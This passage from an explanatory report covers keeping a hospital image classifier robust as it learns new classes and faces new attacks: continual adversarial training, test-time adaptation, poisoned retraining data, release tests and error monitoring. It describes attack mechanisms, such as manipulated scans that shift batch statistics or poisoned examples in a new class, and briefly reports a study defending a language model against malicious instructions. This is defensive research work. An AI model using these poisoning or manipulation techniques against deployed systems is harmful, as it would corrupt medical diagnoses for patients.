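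On photographs of 200 bird species, this raised average AUROC from 81.96% to 84.39%, while accuracy fell from 78.36% to 78.02%. Using narrow functions for every class barely improved AUROC and lowered accuracy by more than two points. TA-KAN also beat MORE on this dataset in both accuracy and AUROC, although MORE used stored images. But TA-KAN's false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate was still 56%, far higher than a hospital would want.

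Resetting the threshold is harder when the old data are gone. Suppose the hospital has scans from only the newest class and sets the threshold so that 95% of them pass. If only 80% of scans from older classes pass at that threshold, and older classes make up 9,500 of 10,000 familiar scans, the detector raises 1,925 false alarms instead of the intended 500. The hospital should keep a small labelled set of scans from every class for setting the threshold. It should leave these scans out of training, because a network tends to be more confident about images it has trained on.

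### Adding classes with adversarial training

Adversarial training makes forgetting worse. Suppose the network is learning the infection, and the training attack alters an infected scan until the network labels it as cancer. Training then lowers the cancer score for that scan, which can also lower it for real cancers. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023) identifies the same mechanism and reports that attacked images push the network away from its past classes more strongly than ordinary images do.

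Replay can only partly counteract this, because old examples are scarce. *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2023) treats the imbalance between old and new classes as the central difficulty. If a system stores 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and has already learned eight classes, it has 250 images of each old class, compared with 5,000 of each new one.

Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, tested many combinations of adversarial training and class-incremental learning. Their own method, FLAIR, makes two changes to the training loss:

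- It trains the new labels only on the outputs for new classes, and keeps the outputs for old classes close to those of the previous network. Learning the infection then no longer directly forces the cancer score down.
- It preserves the previous network's response to small changes. If an attack raised an old class's score by 0.4 in the previous network but raises it by 2.0 in the new one, the loss pushes the new response back towards 0.4. This helps to keep the slopes and curvature small, as adversarial training had made them.

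A version called FLAIR+ also uses more varied copies of the training images. The table shows results with 2,000 stored images and attacks of up to 8/255. CIFAR-100 had ten stages and the other datasets had five. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack. The last column shows how much accuracy under a 20-step attack fell, on average, for earlier batches of classes between just after the network learned them and the end of training.

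| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy lost on old classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training with replay | 52.73% | 23.86% | 59.35 points |
| CIFAR-10 | iCaRL with adversarial training | 57.78% | 25.87% | 13.51 points |
| CIFAR-10 | FLAIR+ | 61.29% | 30.06% | 12.49 points |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training with replay | 19.32% | 7.20% | 29.24 points |
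| CIFAR-100 | iCaRL with adversarial training | 36.47% | 8.20% | 17.92 points |
| CIFAR-100 | FLAIR+ | 38.04% | 14.43% | 8.43 points |
| House numbers | Adversarial training with replay | 62.76% | 18.62% | 56.38 points |
| House numbers | iCaRL with adversarial training | 76.47% | 17.13% | 38.59 points |
| House numbers | FLAIR+ | 83.83% | 40.10% | 2.74 points |

Some robustness on old classes therefore remains, but overall robustness is low. The robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison, which learned all ten classes together, averaged 53.44% under the same kind of attack, compared with 30.06% for FLAIR+. Those models used various networks and training data, so learning in stages does not account for the whole difference.

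The small losses on old classes also make FLAIR+ look better than it is, because they are partly due to its lower starting accuracy. Its overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the 20-step attack was 33.35%, so its accuracy on the earlier batches can have averaged at most about 54% just after the network learned them. The same calculation gives at least 65% for ordinary adversarial training with replay. That figure is probably inflated, though, since a network that favours its newest labels does well on the newest classes.

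Without stored images, the results are much worse. Ordinary adversarial training ended with 18.98% clean accuracy and 16.27% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what a network would achieve if it recognised only the last two of the ten classes. FLAIR raised clean accuracy to 43.64%, but robust accuracy only to 17.02%. FLAIR+ raised robust accuracy to 20.46% by using more varied training images. A hospital that wants to add classes and keep its classifier robust should therefore store old scans if privacy rules allow.

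According to *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, learning in stages with little old data worsens gradient masking, the problem that raised doubts about AROS, so these systems need particularly careful testing. Cho and colleagues used AutoAttack, which reduces the risk of being misled by gradient masking, but they tested only classification. Gupta's and Udayangani's teams tested detection only on unmanipulated images. It is therefore still unclear how well a detector resists manipulation after several rounds of robust class-incremental learning.

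Even after a model is updated, an attacker who has a copy of an earlier version can use it to prepare images that may fool the current one. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) examines this threat, which earlier studies of robust class-incremental learning had not covered. The hospital should therefore test each update against attacks built with its previous models as well as with the new one.

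## Updating a robust model against new kinds of attack

New kinds of attack make a classifier's threat model out of date, just as new diseases make its list of classes out of date. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist image changes with a total size of up to 0.5. The network classified 69.70% of test images correctly under that attack, but only 2.08% under StAdv, which bends an image slightly by shifting its pixels.

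Slight distortions fall outside the threat model because they are large when measured in pixel values. Suppose a vertical edge between black and white runs the full height of a greyscale image 32 pixels tall. Moving the edge sideways by one pixel changes 32 values from 0 to 1, so the total change is √32, or about 5.7. That is more than eleven times the limit, although the picture looks almost the same.

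### Preparing for attacks nobody has described

Some training methods try to cover unforeseen attacks in advance. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces pixel distance with a measure of similarity that is closer to human judgement. Variation regularisation still trains against an ordinary attack, but for each image it also finds the two altered versions whose outputs are furthest apart and penalises the distance between those outputs.

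Dai and colleagues tested variation regularisation against 12 kinds of attack, including artificial snow and wood-grain patterns. The network trained against only one of them, the attack that limits the total size of the change to an image. Variation regularisation raised average accuracy over the 12 attacks from 44.25% to 48.94%. It also raised union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack, from 0.10% to 5.40%. An attacker free to choose among the 12 could still defeat the network on about 95% of images.

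According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the MultiRobustBench benchmark tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that the best defence on this benchmark was 3.30% accurate under the attack that worked best against it. This is worse than random guessing because an attacker steers the classifier away from the correct label. They conclude that a defence should include a way to update the model quickly after deployment.

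### Continual adaptive robustness

Their proposal, continual adaptive robustness, sets a target for a classifier that its builder can update. It consists of three numbers:

- a strict limit on the loss under known attacks
- a looser limit that applies just after a new attack becomes known
- a grace period, after which the strict limit applies again.

Both limits refer to the worst known attack for each input. With a 0-or-1 loss, this worst-case loss equals 1 minus the union accuracy.

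Suppose the hospital lets the classifier mislabel at most 40% of lung scans when an attacker picks the most damaging known attack for each scan, but raises the limit to 70% for 48 hours after researchers publish a new attack. If they publish one at 9 a.m. on Monday, the error rate, with the new attack included, may rise to 70% until 9 a.m. on Wednesday. After that, it must be at most 40% on old and new attacks together.

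The looser limit tests the model already in use, which could not have been trained on the new attack. The grace period tests how quickly the defender can update the model, and the strict limit tests how well the updated model performs. The grace period starts when the defender learns of an attack, so the definition does not cover harm from an attack that stays secret.

The looser limit also covers old attacks, so a hurried update may temporarily weaken protection against them. Dai, Xiang and colleagues also define a more demanding goal, adversarial resilience, which applies the strict limit to old attacks throughout and sets a separate limit on errors on untouched inputs. It assumes the defender sees only altered inputs, whereas continual adaptive robustness assumes the defender knows how each new attack works.

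### Limiting how far an attack moves the outputs

Dai and colleagues study continual robust training, which starts with ordinary adversarial training and fine-tunes the network whenever a new attack appears. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further, usually briefly. In the process, the network may lose its resistance to earlier attacks.

Their remedy is a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's raw class scores. Suppose one attack turns image x into x₁ and another turns it into x₂. The distance between the scores for x₁ and x₂ is at most the distance from x₁'s scores to x's plus the distance from x's scores to x₂'s. If neither attack can move the scores far from those of the untouched image, the two attacked images must have similar scores, and therefore similar losses. This gives:

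gap in average loss between the attacks ≤ M × average of (r₁ + r₂) + sampling error

Here r₁ and r₂ are the greatest distances that the first and second attacks can move an image's scores, and M is the most the loss can change per unit of distance, which is √2 for the usual logarithmic loss. If r₁ averages 0.3 and r₂ averages 0.5, the two average losses differ by at most about 1.13, apart from sampling error.

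The training objective adds the penalty to the loss on attacked images:

E[max over x′ in C(x) of loss(f(x′), y) + λ × max over x′ in C(x) of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖]

C(x) is the set of altered images that the current attack allows, f gives the raw scores, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save time, the program uses a single step to search for the largest movement.

The new method's penalty resembles the one in TRADES, but it also applies when an attack shifts every raw score by the same amount. TRADES does not penalise such a shift because it compares class probabilities, which the shift leaves unchanged.

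The theorem helps explain the idea behind the penalty, but it explains the results less well. It requires a loss that has an upper limit and changes gradually, so it covers neither the logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit, nor the error rate, which jumps between 0 and 1. It would cover a capped logarithmic loss. Training also reduces only the movement caused by the attack in use, and the theorem does not guarantee that the other attack's movement will shrink. Most importantly, the bound compares two attacks on one network, whereas forgetting is a difference between the network before and after an update. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this last gap. Whether the penalty prevents forgetting must therefore be tested by experiment.

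### Four attacks in sequence

The main experiment exposed a CIFAR-10 network to four attacks in turn: changes with a limited total size, StAdv, changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and ReColor, which shifts colours across an image. Adding the penalty during initial training, which used only the first attack, lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.17% to 89.43% and left accuracy under that attack almost unchanged. Accuracy under StAdv, which training had not yet included, rose from 2.08% to 48.23%.

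Dai and colleagues adapted the network to a new attack, StAdv, by fine-tuning it on StAdv alone. Without the penalty, accuracy under the original attack fell from 69.70% to 45.45%. With the penalty in both stages, it fell only from 69.84% to 62.22%. Clean accuracy after the update was also higher with the penalty, at 87.24% compared with 80.89%.

They also tried two ways of mixing old and new attacks. One trains on whichever known attack gives the highest loss for each image, which requires running every attack on every image. The other picks one attack for each batch of images, with each attack's probability proportional to its recent loss. If three attacks have recent losses of 0.5, 1 and 2.5, this method picks them 12.5%, 25% and 62.5% of the time. The table gives union accuracy on all the attacks known at each point.

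| Update method | Two attacks | Three attacks | Four attacks | Final clean accuracy | Hours for last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 41.05% | 7.95% | 2.49% | 90.41% | 3.11 |
| New attack only, with penalty | 55.04% | 36.66% | 19.20% | 90.45% | 4.24 |
| One sampled attack per batch | 48.13% | 28.96% | 29.44% | 86.64% | 2.34 |
| One sampled attack per batch, with penalty | 55.83% | 35.68% | 34.92% | 87.62% | 3.35 |
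| Worst attack for each image | 51.32% | 35.18% | 36.02% | 83.64% | 8.45 |

Training only on the new attack looks acceptable after one update but fails after three. The penalty slows the forgetting but doesn't stop it. Accuracy under StAdv, for instance, fell from 61.50% to 47.33% and then to 25.77% as the network was trained on the next two attacks. Mixing in old attacks works much better, and it is easier than replaying old classes because the hospital can regenerate an old attack on any scan as long as it has kept the method.

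Retraining from scratch on all four attacks, using the worst one for each image, gave a union accuracy of 37.44% and took 61.09 hours. Sampling with the penalty reached 34.92% in 26.86 hours, with 17.17 for the initial training and 9.69 for the three updates. The paper's appendix lists shorter times for the same runs, about 56 and 21 hours, so the exact saving is uncertain but large either way. By the appendix's figures, retraining after every new attack would have taken about 158 hours for the three updates.

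Retraining can also be fast. Using one randomly chosen attack per batch took 13.15 hours and reached a union accuracy of 30.76%, while averaging the loss over all four attacks took 51.55 hours and reached 30.39%.

Whether the penalty is better depends on what the hospital values. Fine-tuning on the worst attack without the penalty gave slightly higher final union accuracy and took about the same total time, 26.75 hours. But its last update was much slower, its clean accuracy was four points lower, and it started from the network that StAdv defeated almost completely.

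None of these networks would meet the hospital's limits of 40% and 70%. Sampling with the penalty ended with a union accuracy of 34.92%, so it would need a strict limit of at least 65%. Its looser limit would have to be about 85%, the error rate when the per-pixel attack arrived, before the network had trained on it. Without the penalty, sampling would need limits of about 71% and 98%. The penalty therefore lowers both limits, but an attacker can still reduce the network's accuracy to about 15% at its worst, only slightly better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

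### Retrain, fine-tune or mix?

Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They also tried a different order of attacks, starting with the per-pixel attack and ending with the attack limited by total size. The table shows the final union accuracy on all four attacks.

| Dataset | First attack | Retraining, worst attack | Fine-tuning, worst attack | Fine-tuning, sampled attack | Fine-tuning, sampled attack with penalty |
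|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Total size | 37.44% | 36.02% | 29.44% | 34.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | Per pixel | 37.44% | 41.48% | 37.23% | 38.24% |
| ImageNette | Total size | 55.31% | 41.40% | 36.31% | 42.62% |
| ImageNette | Per pixel | 55.31% | 54.19% | 50.55% | 51.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Total size | 18.74% | 14.55% | 10.57% | 8.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | Per pixel | 19.15% | 18.61% | 15.83% | 15.96% |

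Retraining did best on ImageNette and CIFAR-100, by a wide margin when the sequence began with the attack limited by total size. On CIFAR-100, the penalty made results for that sequence worse. When the sequence began with the per-pixel attack, fine-tuning on the worst attack almost matched retraining on ImageNette and CIFAR-100 and beat it on CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, changing the order of the attacks helped sampled fine-tuning more than the penalty did.

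A builder may therefore gain more from choosing the first attack well than from adding a penalty. However, the comparison covers only two orders, and the later attacks also changed places, so the effect of the first attack is uncertain. Small differences also mean little, since retraining runs on CIFAR-100 with the same method and the same four attacks differed by as much as one point.

Using random noise instead of the penalty's search takes less computation, but it suits only the initial training. When a network was first trained on the per-pixel attack, penalising the change in its scores under uniform random noise raised union accuracy over the 12 attacks from 1.31% to 8.36%. But it also lowered accuracy under the per-pixel attack from 50.98% to 40.59%, and clean accuracy from 85.53% to 78.04%.

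During fine-tuning, the same noise penalty lowered union accuracy for many of the 144 pairs of old and new attacks that Dai and colleagues tried on ImageNette. The searched penalty usually raised union accuracy, by as much as 8.66 points. It is therefore the better choice for updates, even for a builder who uses noise to speed up initial training.

Speed matters because attacks continue while the new model trains. Suppose an attacker submits ten images an hour altered with StAdv, the second attack in the CIFAR-10 sequence. Retraining on both known attacks takes 23.69 hours. A network without the penalty would mislabel about 232 of the 237 images that arrive in that time. Sampled fine-tuning takes 2.40 hours, so the same network would make about 24 errors. Starting with a network trained with the penalty reduces this to about 18, although the update takes an hour longer. Most of the reduction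 in errors in this example comes from the faster update.

The hospital can fine-tune immediately on a mixture of old and new attacks, deploy that version, and retrain from scratch in the background. If the retrained network has better union accuracy without losing too much clean accuracy, it can replace the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning on the new attack alone makes sense only as a stopgap, and doing so repeatedly is dangerous.

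### Why attacks compete, and separating their defences

In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) offer an explanation for why protecting against pixel changes can conflict with protecting against colour changes. A network must respond to some useful direction of change in the image to tell classes apart, but it must not respond to any change in colour if it is to ignore colour shifts. If the useful direction partly involves colour, the network has to rely on what remains and respond to that more strongly.

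Suppose the useful direction is (3, 4), where the first number measures colour and the second measures shape. The network's slope g must satisfy 3g₁ + 4g₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest such slope has length 0.20. If the network must ignore colour, g₁ is zero and g₂ must be at least 0.25. A small attack with a limit on its total size can then raise the loss by 25% more than before. The argument covers only very small changes and complete insensitivity to colour, so it cannot be used to predict how severe the conflict will be in practice.

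In experiments on CIFAR-100, robustness to one kind of attack conflicted severely with robustness to another. A multi-attack method called RAMP had 25.5% accuracy under a per-pixel attack, as high as a model trained against that attack alone, but only 2.9% under a colour attack. Another method, MNG, had 4.7% accuracy under the per-pixel attack and 30.3% under the colour attack.

TaFD tries to avoid the conflict by using different parameters for different attacks. Pixel attacks mostly add fine detail, while colour attacks change broad areas. A small classifier uses these differences to guess which kind of attack was used, and the network then processes the image with layers trained for that kind. TaFD reached 13.6% accuracy under the pixel attack and 37.4% under the colour attack. Across their experiments, Xie and colleagues report an average robust accuracy up to 11.3 points higher than that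 of the best competing method. But a high average can hide low accuracy under one attack. Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under the worst attack, so TaFD's is at most 13.6% on these two. That limit is still well above those of RAMP (2.9%) and MNG (4.7%).

### Updating larger models

Retraining becomes less practical as models grow. Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, notes that adversarially fine-tuning models that link images and text takes a lot of computation and may not protect against every attack. One response is to leave the large model unchanged and train small additions to it.

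In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) updated CLIP against new kinds of attack using the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. For each new attack, their system adds a small router, which selects and combines trained additions called experts. A separate network decides which router should handle each image. The system keeps a statistical summary of the features from each earlier attack and draws artificial examples from it, so it can train that network without storing old images.

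After the system was updated against seven attacks in turn, its accuracy ranged from 60.71% to 64.14% across the attacks and was 75.92% on untouched images. The best earlier method had 54.82% to 57.65% accuracy under attack and 71.52% on untouched images. These results show that updates can work at this scale, but the attacks were less varied than those used on CIFAR-10. At least four of the seven are different ways of following the slope of the loss to find small pixel changes, so defences against them have much in common.

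The approach also works for language models. In *COPA*, Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to resist nine kinds of malicious instruction, one after another, while replaying the old examples it handled worst. Attacks that searched for effective wording succeeded less than 6% of the time, compared with 25% for an earlier defence and 74% with no defence.

All these methods need enough examples of the new attack, or a way to generate them. A hospital that discovers tampering may have only a few altered scans. *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies updates with so few examples, which make it harder for a model both to generalise to the new attack and to retain its defences against earlier ones.

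Even with plenty of examples, a network may learn to resist the particular altered inputs it trained on but remain vulnerable to new ones produced by the same attack. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) found this in models that search for computer code. Fine-tuning on altered inputs alone reduced the attack's effect but cut the share of ordinary searches with a correct result in the top five from 88.0% to 42.6%. Fine-tuning on a mix of ordinary and altered inputs preserved search quality and protected the model against the attacks prepared earlier. But the updated model was still highly vulnerable when the attacker ran the attack on it again, and the new attacks also worked on other models.

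## Guarding updates against bad data and unnoticed failure

The updates described so far rely on labelled examples, which take time to collect. A new scanner, for example, produces scans from its first day, before radiologists have labelled any of them. Test-time adaptation lets a model adjust itself to unlabelled inputs while it is in use, and can recover much of the accuracy lost to a covariate shift. But nobody checks the adjustments, so the model can reinforce its own mistakes or learn from inputs that an attacker has altered.

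### Adapting to a new scanner without labels

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced a method that inspired many later ones. TENT changes only the network's normalisation layers, which put each feature on a standard scale and hold less than 1% of the parameters. For each batch of inputs, it takes two steps:

1. It replaces the feature averages and standard deviations stored during training with those of the current batch.
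2. It adjusts a multiplier and an offset for each feature to make the network's outputs more confident.

Suppose a feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training scans, and the new scanner raises these to 14 and 4. A value of 18 is one standard deviation above average for the new scanner, but four above according to the stored training figures. Using the batch's own average and standard deviation corrects this.

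The second step lowers the average entropy of the outputs, where p_k is the probability of class k:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% have an entropy of 0.90, while 90%, 5% and 5% have 0.39. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because a network's confident predictions on corrupted images were wrong less often than its uncertain ones.

On severely corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the unadapted network had an error rate of 40.8%. The first step alone reduced it to 17.3%, and both steps together to 14.3%. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, adding the second step lowered the error rate from 49.9% to 44.0%.

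TENT needs a reasonably accurate network to start with. When Wang and colleagues used it to adapt a network from photographs of house numbers to handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 18.2% to 10.0%. In the opposite direction, the error rate started at 71.3% and rose to 79.8%. TENT makes a network more confident in its predictions, which is unlikely to help when most of them are already wrong.

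### New classes and accumulating mistakes

Entropy depends only on how confident the network is, so lowering it can strengthen a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Suppose a scan shows the unknown infection, and the network gives its three labels, all wrong, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. TENT may move these towards 90%, 5% and 5%. The scan's novelty score, 100% minus the highest probability, then falls from 40% to 10%. If the detector rejects scans that score above 30%, it would reject this scan before the adjustment but accept it afterwards. The hospital can avoid this by computing the novelty score with a frozen copy of the original network, but that copy may also reject many ordinary scans from the new scanner.

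Mistakes can build up because each adjustment starts from the parameters the last one left. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes this accumulation and cites evidence that adapting to very uncertain inputs can lower accuracy. In the extreme case, the network gives every input the same label with full confidence, which reduces the entropy of its predictions to zero. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, produced this collapse on mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs by making TENT's adjustments very large.

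A long series of changing conditions can also harm TENT. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) continuously adapted networks to CIFAR-100 photographs as the type of corruption changed. TENT's error rate averaged 60.25%, compared with 46.23% for the unadapted network. Five later methods had error rates of 29% to 32% on the same photographs, so adaptation still helped when the method was better.

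### Manipulated inputs that change other people's results

Test-time adaptation normalises the scans in a batch together, so altering one scan can change the labels predicted for others. In ordinary classification, altering one scan cannot affect another's label.

In a batch of 200 scans, a feature normally has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. If an attacker supplies ten of the scans, with feature values around 50, the batch's average rises to 12 and its standard deviation to about 8.9. An untouched scan with a value of 14 would normally be two standard deviations above average, but it is now only 0.22 standard deviations above. If that feature was important evidence of cancer, most of the evidence has disappeared.

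Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested such attacks on corrupted ImageNet photographs. With ten manipulated images in a batch of 200, they made TENT give an untouched image a wrong label of their choice in 98.67% of trials. With 20, they raised the error rate on all untouched images from 45.45% to 75.01%.

The attacker in these tests had unusual advantages, including knowledge of the network's current parameters and access to everyone else's images. Most of the tests also put no limit on how strange the manipulated images could look. When Wu and colleagues limited changes to 8/255 per pixel, the attack still succeeded almost every time, but it needed 32 images.

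Adversarial training also helps. With a robust network, the success rate fell by about 80% when the attacker had eight images, although attacks with 32 images still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Another defence is to mix the batch's statistics with those from training. If the training statistics get a weight of 0.6 in the example above, the untouched scan is 0.55 standard deviations above average instead of 0.22. Combining this defence with a robust network cut the success rate to about 20% for an attacker with 20 images, with little loss of accuracy on corrupted images.

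Su and colleagues considered a more realistic attacker, who knows the original network but cannot see its current parameters or other users' images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, their strongest attack on TENT raised its error rate on other users' images from 19.72% to 73.86%. The error rates of two more robust methods, CoTTA and ROID, rose by less than five percentage points under any attack tested.

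They also added defences to entropy minimisation one at a time. The table shows error rates on other users' images under two attacks, one using images that the network mislabels with high confidence and the other using images it is very uncertain about. A network that didn't adapt had an error rate of 43.81%.

| Defences | Confident wrong labels | Uncertain outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07% | 73.86% |
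| Ignore uncertain images | 46.24% | 35.86% |
| Also use varied copies of each image | 24.01% | 20.05% |
| Also average the parameters over time | 20.22% | 19.76% |

An attacker can supply images that produce confident mistakes, so ignoring uncertain images is not enough. With that defence alone, the network did worse under the first attack than it would have without adapting. Averaging the parameters over time limits the effect of any short attack. In these experiments each update contributed 0.1% to the average, so ten poisoned updates in a row would make up about 1% of it. All these tests used images from known classes, so they don't show whether the more robust methods cope with new classes.

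### Poisoned scans in the retraining set

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them fails. A system that learns from the inputs it rejects is especially vulnerable, because anyone who can make a scan look novel can get it into the retraining queue. Most detectors are easy to fool into flagging a scan as novel.

A new class is also small. Fifty poisoned scans would make up 0.05% of an established training set of 100,000, but half of a new class with 100 examples. Radiologists can correct wrong labels, but they can't see very small changes in the pixels. If an attacker hides the same faint pattern in many genuine scans of the infection, the network may learn to treat the pattern as a sign of the infection.

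The hospital should therefore store rejected scans separately from the training data until it has confirmed where they came from and radiologists have labelled them. Waiting a few weeks also makes it easier to recognise a sudden flood of similar scans.

A system can also limit how much data any one source contributes. If no clinic may supply more than 10% of a new class with 50 examples, an attacker who controls one clinic's account can add at most five. The limit is useless if the attacker can easily create more accounts, and it may exclude genuine cases when an outbreak begins in one place.

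Before accepting a batch, the hospital can train one version of the network with it and one without, then compare them on a trusted test set that never includes scans from the queue. Suppose that, out of 2,000 trusted scans, adding the batch turns 40 correct answers into errors and 10 errors into correct answers. If each of these 50 changes were equally likely to be an improvement or an error, 40 or more would be errors in only about one in 80,000 comparisons. Two training runs on the same data also differ, so the hospital should retrain both versions and repeat the comparison before concluding that the batch caused the errors.

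A targeted attack can pass a check of overall accuracy. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests of test-time adaptation, the attacker changed the predicted label of a chosen image more than 75% of the time, while accuracy on the other images fell by only about two percentage points. Poisoned training data could have a similarly narrow effect. Separate results for each class, clinic and scanner make such an attack harder to hide but can't rule it out.

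If a problem appears later, the hospital needs to be able to roll back to an earlier version. It should save the network, the detector and the threshold together, because a detector fitted to one network's features may not work with another's. It also needs a record of which scans went into each update, or the next round of training may bring the problem back. But rolling back also removes any classes and defences added since the earlier version.

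### A release test for every update

Even an update trained on good data can make a system worse. The network that Dai and colleagues trained on one new attack after another ended with high clean accuracy but almost no union accuracy. A release test should therefore set a separate condition for each measure instead of combining them into one score.

Suppose the hospital tests an update on 1,000 scans, using two attacks, one that changes pixel values and one that bends the image. The table gives invented results. The accuracy figures are for the classifier without its detector, and the abstention rate is for ordinary scans.

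| Measure | Before | After | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 92% | At least 89% |
| Robust accuracy, pixel attack | 60% | 66% | At least 58% |
| Robust accuracy, bending attack | 50% | 54% | At least 48% |
| Union accuracy | 48% | 38% | At least 46% |
| Detection AUROC, clean | 85% | 86% | At least 84% |
| Detection AUROC, attacked | 60% | 59% | At least 58% |
| Abstention rate | 5% | 6% | At most 7% |

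The update fails because union accuracy has fallen by ten points, even though clean accuracy and accuracy under each attack have risen and the average of the three has gone from 67% to 71%.

This can happen because the two attacks now more often defeat different scans. Before the update, 48% of scans withstood both attacks, 12% withstood only the pixel attack and 2% only the bending attack. Afterwards, 38% withstand both, 28% only the pixel attack and 16% only the bending attack. An attacker who picks the better attack for each scan now succeeds on 62% of them, up from 52%.

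The test should measure the abstention rate because a system can appear more accurate by rejecting more of the difficult scans. The hospital should also report results for the complete system and separately for old and new classes.

The developer has to rerun the attacks on each update. If it tries many versions and releases the first to pass, that version may have passed by luck, so it needs a final test on scans that weren't used in the earlier tests.

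### Monitoring the error rate after release

A release test can't detect changes that happen after release. One way to detect them is to label a sample of scans each day and test whether the error rate has risen, but repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. If each day's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 14 days is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that stays valid however often someone checks it. It raises an alarm when:

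lower limit on the average error since release > upper limit on the original error + tolerance

With high probability, the lower limit holds at all times, so the builder can keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen figure, such as 5%. The method assumes nothing about how the inputs change, except that they are independent of one another.

Suppose the classifier originally misclassified 10% of 1,000 labelled scans, which gives an upper limit of about 12.5% on its error rate. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds when the lower limit on the new error rate exceeds 17.5%.

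This approach ignores harmless shifts, which set off many other monitors. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network on several corrupted versions of handwritten digits. Moving the digits sideways or up and down was the only corruption that consistently caused a harmful rise in errors, although it looked like the mildest change to a person.

The test can be slow because it tracks the average error rate since release. If the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 scans and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 600 scans to reach 17.5%. If the jump comes after 10,000 scans, the average takes another 6,000. To speed up detection, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test does. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, but they can be rare. If each test has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the average wait for one is at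 least 100 steps.

Another approach treats the evidence as winnings from a series of bets. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses this approach to monitor several possible thresholds at once and mark those with too much risk as unreliable. For example, the hospital could bet against the claim that the error rate is at most 10%. It would start with an imaginary stake of 1, then multiply it by 2.8 after each error and by 0.8 after each correct answer. At an error rate of 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the stake doesn't tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. At an error rate of 30%, the stake typically reaches 20 in about 20 scans.

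### Monitoring with few labels or none

These tests need true labels, although they may arrive late. The labels should come from a random sample of scans, because the scans the detector rejects are not typical of the ones it accepts.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) developed a version that needs no labels from deployment, and Schirmer and colleagues extended it to models that adapt as they run. Their monitor uses the network's uncertainty to estimate errors. In simplified form:

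error rate ≥ share of uncertain scans now − share of scans that were uncertain but correct before release

If 30% of scans are now uncertain, and 8% were uncertain but correct before release, the error rate should be at least 22%. The monitor detected TENT's collapse. On severely corrupted ImageNet photographs, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for TENT and three other adaptation methods. For methods that adapt only the network's last layer, the estimate was too low and the alarm failed under severe shifts. The estimate was tighter when the monitor replaced uncertainty with the distance between an image's features and the network's reference point for the closest class.

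The estimate can also be too high. Suppose that on scans from the new scanner, the network is uncertain but correct on 25%, uncertain and wrong on 5%, and confident but wrong on 2%. The true error rate is 7%, but the formula gives at least 22%. The method relies on this mismatch staying small, which can only be checked with labels. It can also miss a new disease if the network is confident about the wrong label.

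*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones from another model. For example, the synthetic labels might give an error rate of 12%. On a sample that radiologists have also labelled, they might give 10% when the true rate is 15%. The corrected estimate is then 12% + (15% − 10%) = 17%. Poor synthetic labels make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it.

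In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. Each step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled images. The average error rate crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a test using only the true labels did so at about step 800. The method of Schirmer and colleagues, which works better on adapting models than on fixed models like the one used here, raised no alarm.

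The synthetic labels therefore saved about 40 steps, but 160 steps still passed before the alarm, during which the network classified about 2,560 images. The limit on the chance of a false alarm was fairly generous, at 25%, and a stricter limit would mean a longer delay.

### Adaptive conformal inference

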